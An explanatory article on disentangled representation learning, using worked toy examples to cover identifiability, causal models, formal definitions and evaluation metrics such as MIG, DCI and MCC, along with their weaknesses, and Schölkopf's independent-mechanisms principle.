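# Disentangled representation learning: one latent direction for each generative factor

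## Latent codes, generative factors and causal models

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to train a model to describe each observation, such as an image, by a short list of numbers. Each number, or each separate group of numbers, should follow one underlying cause of variation in the data. For photographs of faces, one part of the list might follow the person's identity and another their facial expression. Researchers call these causes *generative factors* (or factors of variation) and the list a *latent code*. The code is "latent" because the data do not contain its numbers directly, so the model has to infer them.

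Disentanglement began as an informal goal among neural network researchers. A group around Bernhard Schölkopf, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, later restated it in causal terms.

### A square with two factors

A small artificial data set is enough to introduce most of the terms. Suppose that a computer program draws a white square on a black background, in images of 64 by 64 pixels. The height of the square in the frame, its colour and its orientation never change. Its horizontal position does (measured in pixels from the left edge to the centre of the square), and so does its size, the length of one side. Write z = (z₁, z₂) for a pair of values, with z₁ the position and z₂ the size. The program turns this pair into an image x, which is a list of 4,096 brightness values:

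x = g(z)

The function g is the *mixing function*. Whether a given pixel is white depends on both position and size. A learner receives only the images, not z or g.

Most work in the field assumes that real data also comes from underlying factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-step process that first draws the factors from a probability distribution and then produces an observation from them. With real photographs, the second step may add noise, and nobody knows the full list of factors. The square is much easier because there is no noise and every pair of values gives a different image, so each image contains enough information to determine the square's position and size.

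A common tool for working back is the *autoencoder*, a pair of functions, usually neural networks, that learn together. The *encoder* e takes an image and returns a code, c = e(x). The *decoder* d takes the code and returns an image, the reconstruction. Training adjusts both functions to make the reconstruction error small, for instance the squared difference between original and reconstructed pixels, summed over all training images:

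Σ ‖x − d(e(x))‖²

This requires no labelled images. However, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) point out in *Representation Learning* that an autoencoder can achieve zero error on every input by copying it, without extracting anything. The classical remedy is to make the code short. If the code holds two numbers instead of 4,096, the encoder has to summarise the pixels because it cannot copy them all.

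### Two codes with the same information

If training reduces the error to zero, the two numbers in the code could be the position and the size, or equally well their sum and their difference (position minus size). Both codes contain the same information, because the position and size can be recovered from the sum and difference. Adding the difference to the sum and halving the result gives the position, and subtracting the difference from the sum and halving the result gives the size.

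They behave very differently under editing. For example, we can change one number in the code for a square at position 20 with size 6, then pass the new code to the decoder.

| | Code 1: position, size | Code 2: sum, difference |
|---|---|---|
| Code of the original image | (20, 6) | (26, 14) |
| Add 4 to the first number | position 24, size 6 | position 22, size 8 |
| Add 4 to the second number | position 20, size 10 | position 22, size 4 |

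Changing one number in the first code either moves the square or resizes it, whereas changing any one number in the second does both. The first code is a *disentangled representation* of this data set, and the second is entangled.

Each coordinate of a code is a *latent dimension*. The more general term *latent direction* means any line in the space of codes along which a factor varies. In the second code, position has no dimension of its own, but it does have a direction, because adding the same amount to both numbers moves the square without changing its size. Someone who knew this could still change position alone. But a person who receives only the trained model has no table like the one above and does not know which direction to use.

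The reconstruction error gives no help in choosing between the codes. Let T be the operation that turns position and size into their sum and difference, and let T⁻¹ undo it. If the encoder applies T at the end and the decoder applies T⁻¹ at the start, the two cancel:

d(T⁻¹(T(e(x)))) = d(e(x))

*Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) makes this point for every invertible operation on the code, including those far more complicated than a sum and a difference. Any reason to prefer the first code must therefore be something other than accurate reconstruction.

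### Where the aim came from

Statisticians had worked for years on a related problem called *independent component analysis* (ICA). In the textbook example, several microphones record several people talking at once, and each recording is a weighted sum of the voices. The task is to recover the separate voices, assuming they are statistically independent. Bengio and colleagues noted that this resembled their own goal, but they doubted that a linear transformation, a weighted sum of this kind, could adequately relate independent factors to complex real data. For example, averaging an image of a white square on the left with one of the square on the right gives two grey squares, not one white square in the middle.

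Neural networks can represent nonlinear mixing, and around 2012 several researchers built models specifically to separate factors. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) uses the example of faces, where a person's identity may dominate the pixels of a photograph even when the task is to recognise the expression. Computer vision researchers usually designed features that ignore the unwanted factor. This works for a single task, but features that ignore identity are useless for recognising whose face it is.

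In a 2013 review, Bengio and colleagues turned this observation into a general programme. They distinguished *invariant* features, which discard information irrelevant to the task, from disentangled features, which keep that information and sort it. Because it is hard to predict what later tasks will need, they recommended separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as practical. They wrote that how to turn this into a training objective was an open question.

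Researchers wanted such a code largely for what they hoped it would do, and their boldest hope was for transfer, the use of what a model has learned on one problem for another. According to *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), if researchers could separate the factors, "we would have almost solved the learning problem". The reasoning is that a new task usually depends on only a few factors, so a simple predictor could pick out the relevant numbers from a handful of labelled examples. Suter and colleagues give the example of a robot that needs an object's shape and position to grasp it, but its colour and position to point at everything red. Bengio and colleagues called the advantage in transfer a hypothesis, and saw support for it in two 2011 competitions that representation-learning methods won. Those wins are good evidence that learned codes can carry over to new tasks, but much weaker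 evidence that separated factors were the reason.

Another hope was control, meaning that a designer could generate new images while holding chosen factors fixed. *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training* (2016) proposes this application. With the square, the designer could ask for the same square at every position. Advocates also claim that disentangled codes are interpretable, since a person can read the code if each number follows one factor. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists interpretability beside control and generalisation. As late as 2020, Locatello and colleagues could not confirm that disentangled codes reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks, and they asked the field to demonstrate concrete benefits.

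### Causal models and interventions

In the square data set, position and size vary without regard to each other. In much real data some factors influence others, and a bare list of factors leaves that out. A *structural causal model* describes such influences with one equation for each variable:

X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i), for i = 1, …, n

PA_i stands for the direct causes of X_i (its "parents"), f_i is a function, and U_i is a noise term that covers every influence the model does not explain. The noise terms are independent of one another, and no chain of causes may lead back to its own start. The sign := marks an assignment, meaning that the right side produces the left side, not the reverse.

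Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, use an example with two variables, the altitude A of a weather station and its average temperature T. With invented numbers, and altitude in kilometres, the equations might be

A := U_A
T := 15 − 6A + U_T

Suppose the noise U_T is small. From a station's recorded average of 3 degrees, we can infer that it stands at about 2 kilometres. If an engineer uses a cooling machine to hold a station's thermometer at 3 degrees, the station's altitude does not change. In the model, this intervention replaces the second equation by T := 3 and leaves the first alone. Moving the station up to 2 kilometres replaces the first equation by A := 2, and the temperature drops to about 3 degrees because the second equation still holds.

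Such a replacement is an *intervention*. P(A | T = 3) is the distribution of altitudes among stations that happen to show 3 degrees, while P(A | do(T = 3)) is the distribution after someone forces the temperature to that value. The second is the same as the original distribution of altitudes. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of open umbrellas, which are a sign of rain, although closing them does not stop it. An intervention can also change an equation without fixing the variable at one value, as a warmer climate would by raising the 15 in the second equation. The literature calls this kind of intervention "soft" or "imperfect".

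The causal model is trivial for the program that draws squares, because neither factor has a parent and each equation contains only noise. Schölkopf and colleagues observe that much of the work on disentanglement deals with this special case. Suppose instead that a camera films square tiles on a conveyor belt that approaches the lens as it runs to the right. Position is now a cause of apparent size. Swapping a tile for a larger one doesn't change the position, but pushing a tile along the belt changes both position and apparent size.

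Factors can also be correlated without either causing the other. Suter and colleagues mention 3D printers that can print certain shapes only in some colours, which makes shape and colour correlated in the data, although changing one would not change the other. They count such a process as disentangled because their definition excludes causal effects between factors but allows correlation from a shared cause.

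Schölkopf and his colleagues contributed a causal formulation of disentanglement, built on the principle that the mechanisms of a system neither influence nor inform one another, and a large test of existing methods, for which Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models. They did not invent the idea that each dimension should encode one factor. Suter and colleagues, including Schölkopf, call it the most widely accepted notion of disentanglement and cite other researchers for it. Wang and colleagues give a version as a numbered definition and attribute it to the review by Bengio and colleagues, who in fact discuss disentangling more loosely. They even expect some factors, such as the location of an object in space, to need a group of numbers. The connection between causality and disentanglement has since become common enough that *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition*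 (2024) presents causal representation learning, the search for causal variables in raw data, as a way to recover disentangled representations.

### What identifiability means

In statistics, whether any amount of data can determine the right code is a question of *identifiability*. A quantity is identifiable if all models that fit the data equally well give it the same value, apart from differences accepted in advance as harmless. If a quantity is not identifiable, even an infinite supply of the same kind of data will not reveal it.

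*Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) uses storks to illustrate the problem. Across European countries, the number of storks correlates with the human birth rate. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or a third variable such as economic development might affect both. All three causal models can produce the same observations, so without further assumptions we can't tell which is right from data on storks and births. An intervention could help. If someone doubled the number of storks and births stayed the same, that would rule out the first model.

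Two latent codes usually count as equivalent if they differ only in the order of the factors and the scale on which they record each one. For example, a code for the square that lists size before position, or that stores the logarithm of the size, is as good as the original. Factors that can be recovered up to these differences are said to be *identified up to permutation and element-wise transformation*. The sum-and-difference code is not equivalent to the original because each of its numbers mixes both factors.

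An assumption about the factors can sometimes exclude a rival code. If position and size are independent and each is spread evenly over its range, their sum and difference are dependent, because the largest possible sum occurs only when both factors are at their maximum, which fixes the difference. A learner that requires independent latents can therefore reject a code that uses the sum and difference. If both factors instead followed Gaussian distributions (bell curves) of the same width, the sum and difference would also be independent, and requiring independence would not exclude the code. This is why identifiability in linear ICA depends on non-Gaussian components.

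When the mixing is nonlinear, independence is no longer enough to identify the factors, even if they are uniformly distributed. Locatello and colleagues proved that the disentangled code cannot be identified from unlabelled data without further assumptions about the model and the data. Researchers are still working out which assumptions are enough. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025), for example, derives conditions that restrict how the factors produce the observations but make no statistical assumptions about the factors.

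## What it means for one dimension to capture one factor, and how it is scored

Researchers have proposed at least four formal versions of the idea that each dimension should follow one factor. These versions agree on easy cases, such as a code that lists the position and size of a square, but disagree on other codes. The numerical scores that papers report disagree in the same ways.

### One change, one dimension

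In Locatello and colleagues' informal definition, a change in a single factor should lead to a change in a single part of the representation. Almudévar and Ortega (2024) point out in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* that other researchers state the reverse requirement, that a change in a single dimension should correspond to a change in a single factor.

Two codes for the square show that these requirements are different. In the code (position, position, size), each dimension follows one factor, but moving the square changes two dimensions. An encoder could also pack both factors into one number, 100 × position + size, so that a square at position 20 with size 6 has the code 2006. A change in either factor then changes exactly one dimension, but the code does not separate the factors, because its only dimension follows both.

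### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

*Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) splits disentanglement into three properties. Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams independently proposed the same three that year under different names.

| Property | Ridgeway and Mozer | Eastwood and Williams |
|---|---|---|
| Each dimension carries information about at most one factor | modularity | disentanglement |
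| One dimension, or only a few, carry the information about each factor | compactness | completeness |
| A simple rule recovers the value of each factor from the code | explicitness | informativeness |

The code that stores position twice is modular but not fully compact, while the packed code 2006 is compact but not modular. The sum-and-difference code is neither modular nor compact, but it is explicit because a linear rule recovers both factors.

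Authors differ on how simple the mapping from the code to the factor has to be. Ridgeway and Mozer ask for a simple one, such as a linear mapping. Almudévar and Ortega require only that the code retain all the information about the factor, however hard it is to extract.

### Recovery up to order and scale

Work on identifiability uses a single equation. With g as the mixing function and e as the encoder, the code is disentangled when

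e(g(z)) = h(z) = P D(z)

The function h maps the true factors to the code. D rescales each factor separately: D(z) = (D₁(z₁), …, D_d(z_d)), where d is the number of factors and each D_i is an invertible function of one number. P is a permutation matrix, which only changes the order. For example, if D doubles the position and triples the size, and P swaps them, then for a square at position 20 with size 6, D gives (40, 18) and P turns that into (18, 40).

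*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) compares this class of functions with the affine maps h(z) = Az + b, where A is any invertible matrix and b is a constant vector. Neither class contains the other. D can cube each factor, which no affine map can do, while the sum-and-difference code is affine but no choice of P and D produces it. A theorem that guarantees recovery up to an affine map therefore guarantees that the code contains the information about the factors, but not that it separates them.

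The equation holds only if the code is both modular and compact and captures every factor. It also assumes that the code has as many dimensions as there are factors. For longer codes, Joshi and colleagues require only that some subset of the dimensions satisfy the equation, and they ignore the rest.

### Why an angle needs two numbers

Strict one-to-one coding cannot represent an angle continuously. Suppose the images show an arrow that can point in any direction θ. If the code stores θ in degrees, 359° and 1° are 358 apart in the code, even though the two images look almost identical. Choosing a different number does not help, because a number that varies continuously as the arrow makes a full turn must return to its starting value. It therefore passes through the values in between at least twice, which gives two different directions the same code.

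Two numbers, sin θ and cos θ, solve the problem because they change smoothly all the way round and each direction has its own pair. Neither number is enough by itself. For example, the sine is 0.5 at both 30° and 150°, and only the cosine (0.87 or −0.87) distinguishes the two angles.

Ridgeway and Mozer used this example to argue that disentanglement should mean modularity and explicitness, not compactness. They also objected to compactness on practical grounds, because forcing a network to find the shortest possible code may leave training stuck in a poor solution, whereas many equally good codes exist if some redundancy is allowed.

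The usual reply is to match each factor to its own group of dimensions, so that the sine and cosine together count as capturing the angle. Locatello and colleagues mention this extension. Someone then has to decide which dimensions belong together, and if all of them form a single group, every code meets the criterion.

### Symmetry groups

In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) offered a principled way to decide. They start from transformations of the world that change some properties and leave others alone, such as moving an object or changing its colour, rather than from a list of factors. These transformations form a mathematical *group*, meaning that any two can be applied one after the other and each has an inverse.

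Suppose the group G splits into two subgroups, G = G₁ × G₂, so that every transformation is a pair (g₁, g₂) whose parts operate separately. Let f be the route from a state of the world w, through the image, to the code. The code is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets two conditions:

- Transforming the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then transforming the code: f(g·w) = g·f(w).
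- The code space splits into two parts, and each subgroup changes only its own: (g₁, g₂)·(v₁, v₂) = (g₁·v₁, g₂·v₂).

Higgins and colleagues work through a small grid world in which an object moves in two directions and changes hue. A version with two factors is enough here. An object sits in one of four cells in a row, x = 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a step to the right from the last cell brings it back to the first. Its hue c also takes four values on a colour wheel. The code is

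f(x, c) = (cos 90°x, sin 90°x, cos 90°c, sin 90°c)

| State | Code |
|---|---|
| x = 0, c = 0 | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| after one step right | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| after one hue step instead | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| after both, in either order | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

A step to the right rotates only the first pair of numbers, by a quarter turn, and a hue step rotates only the second pair. In the last cell, the first pair is (0, −1), and another quarter turn brings it back to (1, 0), its value in the first cell. Each factor therefore takes up two dimensions.

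A rotation acts linearly on the code, so this example also meets a stronger definition, *linear* disentanglement, which requires every transformation to act on the code as a matrix. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) states this definition for any number of subgroups. Higgins and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on their grid world. Its code had one dimension for each of the two coordinates and one for the hue, each roughly proportional to its factor. They judged the code approximately disentangled but not linearly disentangled, since each step added a constant to it and the wrap-around at the edges had disappeared.

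The definition also excludes some separations that look natural, such as giving an object's rotation about each of three axes its own dimension. Turning the object 90° about one axis and then 90° about another gives a different result from the same turns in the opposite order, so the rotations do not split into independent subgroups. Orientation therefore has to occupy one joint part of the code, although that part can still be separate from colour.

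A group may still split in more than one way. In the two-factor example, the same moves also split into "step right" and "step right while advancing the hue". A code that stores x − c in one pair of dimensions and c in the other is disentangled with respect to that split, even though its first pair mixes position with hue. The sum-and-difference code has the same ambiguity. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that unhelpful splits exist, but assume that the structure of the world makes one split natural. They suggest that an agent could discover it by acting and observing what stays the same.

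### Scores built on information and prediction

All the scores below compare a code with the true factors, so researchers can compute them only on data whose factors they know, usually synthetic images. Locatello and colleagues divide the scores into two families, the first of which relies on interventions. For example, a researcher might intervene on one factor in each batch of images and test whether a classifier can identify that factor from the codes. Suter and colleagues' interventional robustness score also belongs to this family. Scores in the second family start from a table with a row for each dimension and a column for each factor, where each entry measures how strongly that dimension and factor are related.

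For the *mutual information gap* (MIG), which Ricky Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, the entries are mutual information. I(c_i; z_j) measures how much knowledge of dimension c_i reduces uncertainty about factor z_j, and it is zero if the two are independent. The score takes the two best dimensions for each factor, subtracts the lower value from the higher, and divides by the factor's entropy H(z_j), its total uncertainty:

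MIG = (1/d) Σ_j [I(best; z_j) − I(second best; z_j)] / H(z_j)

A high MIG means that, for each factor, one dimension holds much more information than any other, which is compactness. MIG does not measure modularity. For example, if the packed code (100 × position + size) has a second dimension that is always zero, the first dimension holds all the information about both factors. MIG still reaches its maximum of 1, provided the bins are fine enough to register the last two digits.

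Ridgeway and Mozer compare the entries along a row instead. Let θ_i be the largest entry in row i. They measure how far the remaining entries are from zero:

modularity of dimension i = 1 − Σ_(other j) I(c_i; z_j)² / (θ_i² (d − 1))

If position and size have equal entropy, the packed dimension scores 0, the worst possible value. A separate score, explicitness, measures how accurately a logistic regression on the whole code recovers each value of each factor.

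Eastwood and Williams's score, *DCI*, takes its name from disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It replaces mutual information with the behaviour of a trained predictor:

1. Train a model, such as a random forest, to predict each factor from the full code.
2. Record R_ij, the importance of dimension i in predicting factor j.
3. Divide each row by its sum, so that it becomes a probability distribution over the factors. The disentanglement of dimension i is D_i = 1 − H(row i)/log d, where H is the entropy, −Σ p log p. It is 1 if the dimension matters for one factor only and 0 if it matters equally for all.
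4. Do the same for the columns. The completeness of factor j is C_j = 1 − H(column j)/log m, where m is the number of dimensions.
5. Average the D_i and the C_j, weighting each by its share of the total importance.
6. Compute informativeness as the average over the factors of 1 minus the predictor's normalised error.

As a test, suppose the arrow's two factors are its angle θ and its length, and the code is (sin θ, cos θ, length).

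| Importance for predicting | angle | length |
|---|---|---|
| sin θ | 1 | 0 |
| cos θ | 1 | 0 |
| length | 0 | 1 |

Each row has only one nonzero entry, so each dimension has a disentanglement of 1. Dividing the angle column by its sum gives (½, ½, 0). Its entropy is log 2, so the completeness of the angle is 1 − log 2/log 3 = 1 − log₃ 2, or about 0.37. The length has a completeness of 1. Since the angle accounts for two thirds of the total importance, overall completeness is about 0.58.

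The low value correctly reflects that the angle is spread over two dimensions, but it does not show whether both are needed. A code that stores a square's position twice and its size once gives the same table if the predictor divides the importance evenly between the two copies.

In 2023 Eastwood, Schölkopf and others extended DCI to *DCI-ES* by adding two scores, explicitness and size. Explicitness measures how complex a predictor must be to recover a factor. The researcher plots prediction error against the predictor's capacity, takes the area under the curve, and computes E = 1 − area/Z, where Z is a normalising constant. Size is S = d/m, the number of factors divided by the number of dimensions, which is 2/3 for the arrow.

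*InfoMEC*, by Hsu and colleagues (also 2023), returns to mutual information. Let N_ij be I(c_i; z_j) divided by the entropy of z_j. For modularity, take the largest entry of each row as a share of the row's sum, and call the average of these shares A:

InfoM = (A − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d)

The subtraction makes the score zero when every dimension carries equal information about every factor. The compactness score, InfoC, applies the same formula to columns, with m in place of d. The explicitness score, InfoE, measures how well a simple predictor recovers the factors from the whole code.

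### Matching dimensions to factors

Papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA mostly use something simpler, the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). In a review of 62 such papers from 2020 to 2025, Joshi and colleagues found that 25 used MCC, nine used R² (the share of a factor's variance that a regression on the code explains) and two used DCI. To compute MCC, one pairs each factor with a different dimension and averages the absolute correlations, choosing the pairing π that makes the average as large as possible:

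MCC = (1/d) max_π Σ_i |Corr(z_i, c_π(i))|

With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, a score of 1 means the latent dimensions match the factors up to reordering the dimensions and rescaling them linearly. Spearman's rank correlation also allows nonlinear rescalings that preserve the order of the values.

The next table applies the scores to three codes. It assumes independent, uniformly distributed factors, and for the last code factors with equal spread.

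| | sin θ, cos θ, length | position, position, size | sum, difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| InfoM | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| InfoC | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |
| MCC (Pearson) | 0.89 | 1 | 0.71 |

MCC is perfect for the code with a useless copy but lower for the code that needs both of its angle dimensions, because the sine has a correlation of only 0.78 with the angle. The sum and difference code scores 0.71 even though it doesn't separate the factors at all, so an MCC of 0.7 is much weaker evidence of disentanglement than it seems.

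### When factors depend on one another

The three codes above have independent factors and unlimited data, but real factors are rarely independent. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of fruit, where most things shaped like a banana are yellow. A dimension that encodes only shape still carries information about colour, so a perfect encoder loses points under a score that requires zero mutual information with every other factor.

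They propose a conditional requirement instead: once we know the shape, the shape dimension should provide no further information about colour. The dimension should also carry no information about nuisances, such as shadows, that belong to no factor of interest. Two ratios measure how far a code meets these requirements. *Minimality*, I(c_i; z_j)/I(z_j; x), is the fraction of the information in a dimension that concerns its factor, where x is the image. *Sufficiency*, I(c_i; z_j)/I(c_i; x), is the fraction of the available information about the factor that the dimension contains.

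Almudévar and Ortega tested the scores on artificial codes for four factors, varying how dependent the factors were and how much the codes mixed them. For perfectly separated codes, minimality and sufficiency stayed at 1 however dependent the factors were. MIG and both DCI scores fell short of 1 even for independent factors, and MIG and modularity never reached their maximum under the strongest dependence. In that last setting, though, all four factors are the same variable, so it is hard to say what separating them would mean.

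They also trained 36 encoders on each of three image data sets. As they made the factors more dependent on one another, sufficiency remained as strongly rank-correlated with a classifier's accuracy, while the other scores' correlations dropped. Some of this agreement comes from the experiment's design, because the classifier could use only one dimension per prediction and sufficiency measures the information in the best single dimension. Because it measures only one dimension, sufficiency also handles angles no better than the older scores do. If the arrow points in whole degrees, the sine alone holds about 88 per cent of the information about its direction, and sufficiency for the angle cannot exceed that.

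Dependence can also make scores too high. Joshi and colleagues built their codes from known factors by formula, without training a network, so that any failure had to come from the score. In one case each dimension contains some of the other factor: c₁ = z₁ + εz₂ and c₂ = εz₁ + z₂, with ε between 0 and 1. If the factors have unit variance and correlation ρ, each dimension's correlation with its own factor is

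(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

For ε = 0.5, MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. MCC does not approach 1 for every mixture as the factors become highly correlated, although Joshi and colleagues conclude that it does for mixed codes. For the sum and difference, the same correlation of 0.9 lowers MCC from 0.71 to 0.60, because the difference between two nearly equal factors is only weakly correlated with either. In both cases, MCC changes with the data even though the encoder stays the same. R² does not have this problem, but it is 1 for every invertible linear mixture, so it cannot detect that kind of entanglement.

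Some factors are fully determined by others. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature fixes the resistance, and the voltage is the current times the resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A code that holds just temperature and current therefore keeps all the information. Scores based on prediction can account for this when a factor depends on one other factor, but none of the scores Joshi and colleagues tested could do so when a factor depends jointly on two others, as voltage does. If a code instead holds all four quantities in separate dimensions, a flexible predictor can compute the resistance from the temperature dimension, which spreads that dimension's importance across factors and lowers DCI disentanglement below 1.

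### Lost factors, extra dimensions and small samples

A code can also score well after losing most of the factors. Joshi and colleagues tested codes that kept some of ten independent factors, each in its own dimension, and dropped the rest. Their version of MCC stayed at 1.0 even with one factor left, because it averages only over matched pairs. They also prove that DCI disentanglement and completeness approach 1 in this setting as the sample grows, because a factor that no dimension predicts has zero importance and so no weight in the average. However, they describe their experimental results for disentanglement inconsistently, as perfect after the loss of nine factors in one caption and as steadily declining in another. DCI's informativeness score should fall when factors are lost, so reporting disentanglement alone is risky.

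Extra dimensions can make the scores too low or too high. When Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over more dimensions without mixing the factors, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although every factor remained recoverable. For codes that mixed all the factors linearly, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of dimensions grew from 1.5 to ten times the number of factors.

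Small samples inflate MCC even for a code of pure noise. In a sample of n images, the correlation between a random dimension and a factor is rarely exactly zero. It typically has a size of about 1/√n, and since MCC picks the best match among m dimensions, it picks the largest accident. When there are many more dimensions than factors, the expected score is at least roughly

√(2 log m / n)

In the simulations, which also covered codes with as many dimensions as factors, noise reached an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many dimensions as samples. Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when m/n, the ratio of dimensions to samples, exceeds 0.1. But their formula does not depend on that ratio alone. It gives 0.21 for 10 dimensions and 100 samples, and 0.04 for 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 samples, although the ratio is the same. They also recommend computing every score on a random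 code of the same length with the same number of samples and reporting the result beside the real one, which is a safer guide.

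## The causal formulation of Schölkopf and colleagues

Every score in the previous section compares a code with a predefined list of factors. Schölkopf and colleagues start instead with the process that produces the data. Each variable in that process has a *causal mechanism*, the rule or conditional distribution that produces it from its direct causes. They want a representation to recover variables whose mechanisms can change one at a time, which is different from finding one dimension for each statistically independent factor. Yoshua Bengio wanted to separate the factors with deep learning, and Schölkopf recalls arguing to him that this was a causal question. Their opinions later converged, and Bengio is a co-author of the 2021 paper.

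### One distribution, two factorisations

If the noise terms of a structural causal model are independent, the joint distribution of its variables is a product with one term for each mechanism:

P(S_1, …, S_n) = Π_i P(S_i | PA_i)

As before, PA_i stands for the direct causes of S_i. Schölkopf and colleagues call this the *causal* or *disentangled factorisation*. Probability theory allows many other products for the same distribution, such as

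P(S_1, …, S_n) = Π_i P(S_i | S_(i+1), …, S_n)

Schölkopf and colleagues call a factorisation *entangled* if it conditions each variable on all the variables after it in an arbitrary list, whether or not they are its causes. An entangled factorisation gives the same probabilities as the causal one, so the two fit data from an unchanging system equally well, but they behave differently once the system changes.

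For the weather stations from the first section, Schölkopf and colleagues imagine one data set from Austria and another from Switzerland. The countries may have different shares of high stations, but altitude lowers temperature by much the same physics in both. In an example with invented numbers, each station is either high or low and either cold or warm. In both countries, 90 per cent of high stations and 20 per cent of low stations are cold. In country 1, 30 per cent of the stations are high, and in country 2, 60 per cent are.

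The reverse factorisation starts from temperature, so we have to calculate its terms. In country 1,

P(cold) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41
P(high | cold) = 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.66

| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal: altitude, then temperature** | | |
| P(high) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| P(cold), given high | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(cold), given low | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Reverse: temperature, then altitude** | | |
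| P(cold) | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| P(high), given cold | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| P(high), given warm | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The countries differ only in their share of high stations, so only that number changes in the causal factorisation, whereas all three numbers change in the reverse one. Someone who takes a causal model from country 1 to country 2 only has to re-estimate that share. Someone who takes the reverse model and keeps P(high | cold) at 0.66 will badly underestimate how many of the cold stations are high.

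The same thing happens when the mechanism for temperature changes. Suppose country 1 warms only in the mountains, so that P(cold | high) falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The other two causal numbers stay the same, while the reverse numbers become 0.35, 0.60 and 0.14.

### No influence and no information

The assumption behind this example is the *independent causal mechanisms* (ICM) principle: the process that generates a system's variables consists of autonomous modules that neither influence nor inform one another. Applied to the causal factorisation, it makes two claims:

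- Changing one mechanism P(S_i | PA_i) does not change any other mechanism.
- Knowing some of the mechanisms gives no information about another one.

The claim about influence is the older of the two. Schölkopf traces it to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who assumed in 1944 that changing one equation of a model leaves the others unchanged. Schölkopf says his own group's contribution was perhaps to unify such ideas with the claim about information.

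The weather station example fits both claims. Building new stations in the mountains does not change how altitude cools the air, and the share of high stations gives no information about how strong that cooling is. By contrast, the terms of the reverse factorisation do carry information about one another. Suppose a person has all the figures for country 1 and learns only that P(cold) is 0.62 in country 2. If the physics is the same in both countries, they can calculate that the share of high stations in country 2 is (0.62 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.6, and therefore that P(high | cold) is 0.87.

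The principle can fail in vision. The Beuchet chair consists of two separate objects that look like a single chair from one particular viewpoint. An object's structure is normally independent of the viewer's position, and human perception relies on this, so viewers at that spot mistakenly see a single chair. A virtual-reality headset breaks the independence more thoroughly, because it tracks the wearer's head and redraws the scene to match.

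The principle concerns mechanisms, not variables. Altitude and temperature are strongly dependent even though their mechanisms are independent. Independent noise terms are not enough to define independent mechanisms, since a mechanism can be a fixed function with no noise. Ordinary statistics has no natural way to measure the information in such a function.

Dominik Janzing and Schölkopf therefore restated the claim about information in algorithmic terms. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Write two mechanisms as strings m₁ and m₂. They are independent if compressing them together saves no space compared with compressing them separately:

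K(m₁, m₂) ≈ K(m₁) + K(m₂)

No program can calculate K for every string, so nobody can use this definition as a test, but it does suggest a rough comparison of how many numbers each factorisation needs. Describing both countries takes four numbers in the causal factorisation, because they share the two cooling probabilities, and six in the reverse one if we simply list its terms. Schölkopf finds it plausible that, across several related data sets, the correct causal structure generally gives the most compact description.

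We can sometimes use the claim about information to tell cause from effect within a single data set. Let X be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let Y := X². The square function is nearly flat close to 0, so many values of X give a small Y, and the density of Y is highest near 0. This density equals 1/(2√y), the slope of the inverse function x = √y. The distribution of Y therefore contains information about the function that leads back to X, whereas the even distribution of X contains no information about squaring. More generally, Schölkopf writes that if the cause's distribution and the function are independent, the density of the effect tends to be high where the function has a small slope.

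Schölkopf and his colleagues drew a testable prediction from this asymmetry about semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs. The unlabelled inputs may help if the labels cause the inputs, but they should be useless if the inputs cause the labels, because the distribution of a cause carries no information about how it produces its effect. According to Schölkopf, the results of the group's later meta-analysis of published benchmark studies were consistent with the prediction. This is some evidence that the principle describes real data, although the same group proposed the theory and tested it. An encoder also works from effects (images) back to causes (factors), so unlabelled images can hold some information about the encoder, but the result of Locatello and colleagues implies that they do not hold enough to determine it.

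### Sparse mechanism shift

A joint distribution is the product of its mechanisms, so it can change only if at least one of them changes. According to the claim about influence, changing one mechanism does not change the others. An event that acts on one mechanism, such as building new mountain stations, therefore changes only one term of the causal factorisation.

Schölkopf and colleagues generalise this into the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few terms of the causal factorisation. In an entangled factorisation, a change to one physical mechanism may alter many or all of the terms.

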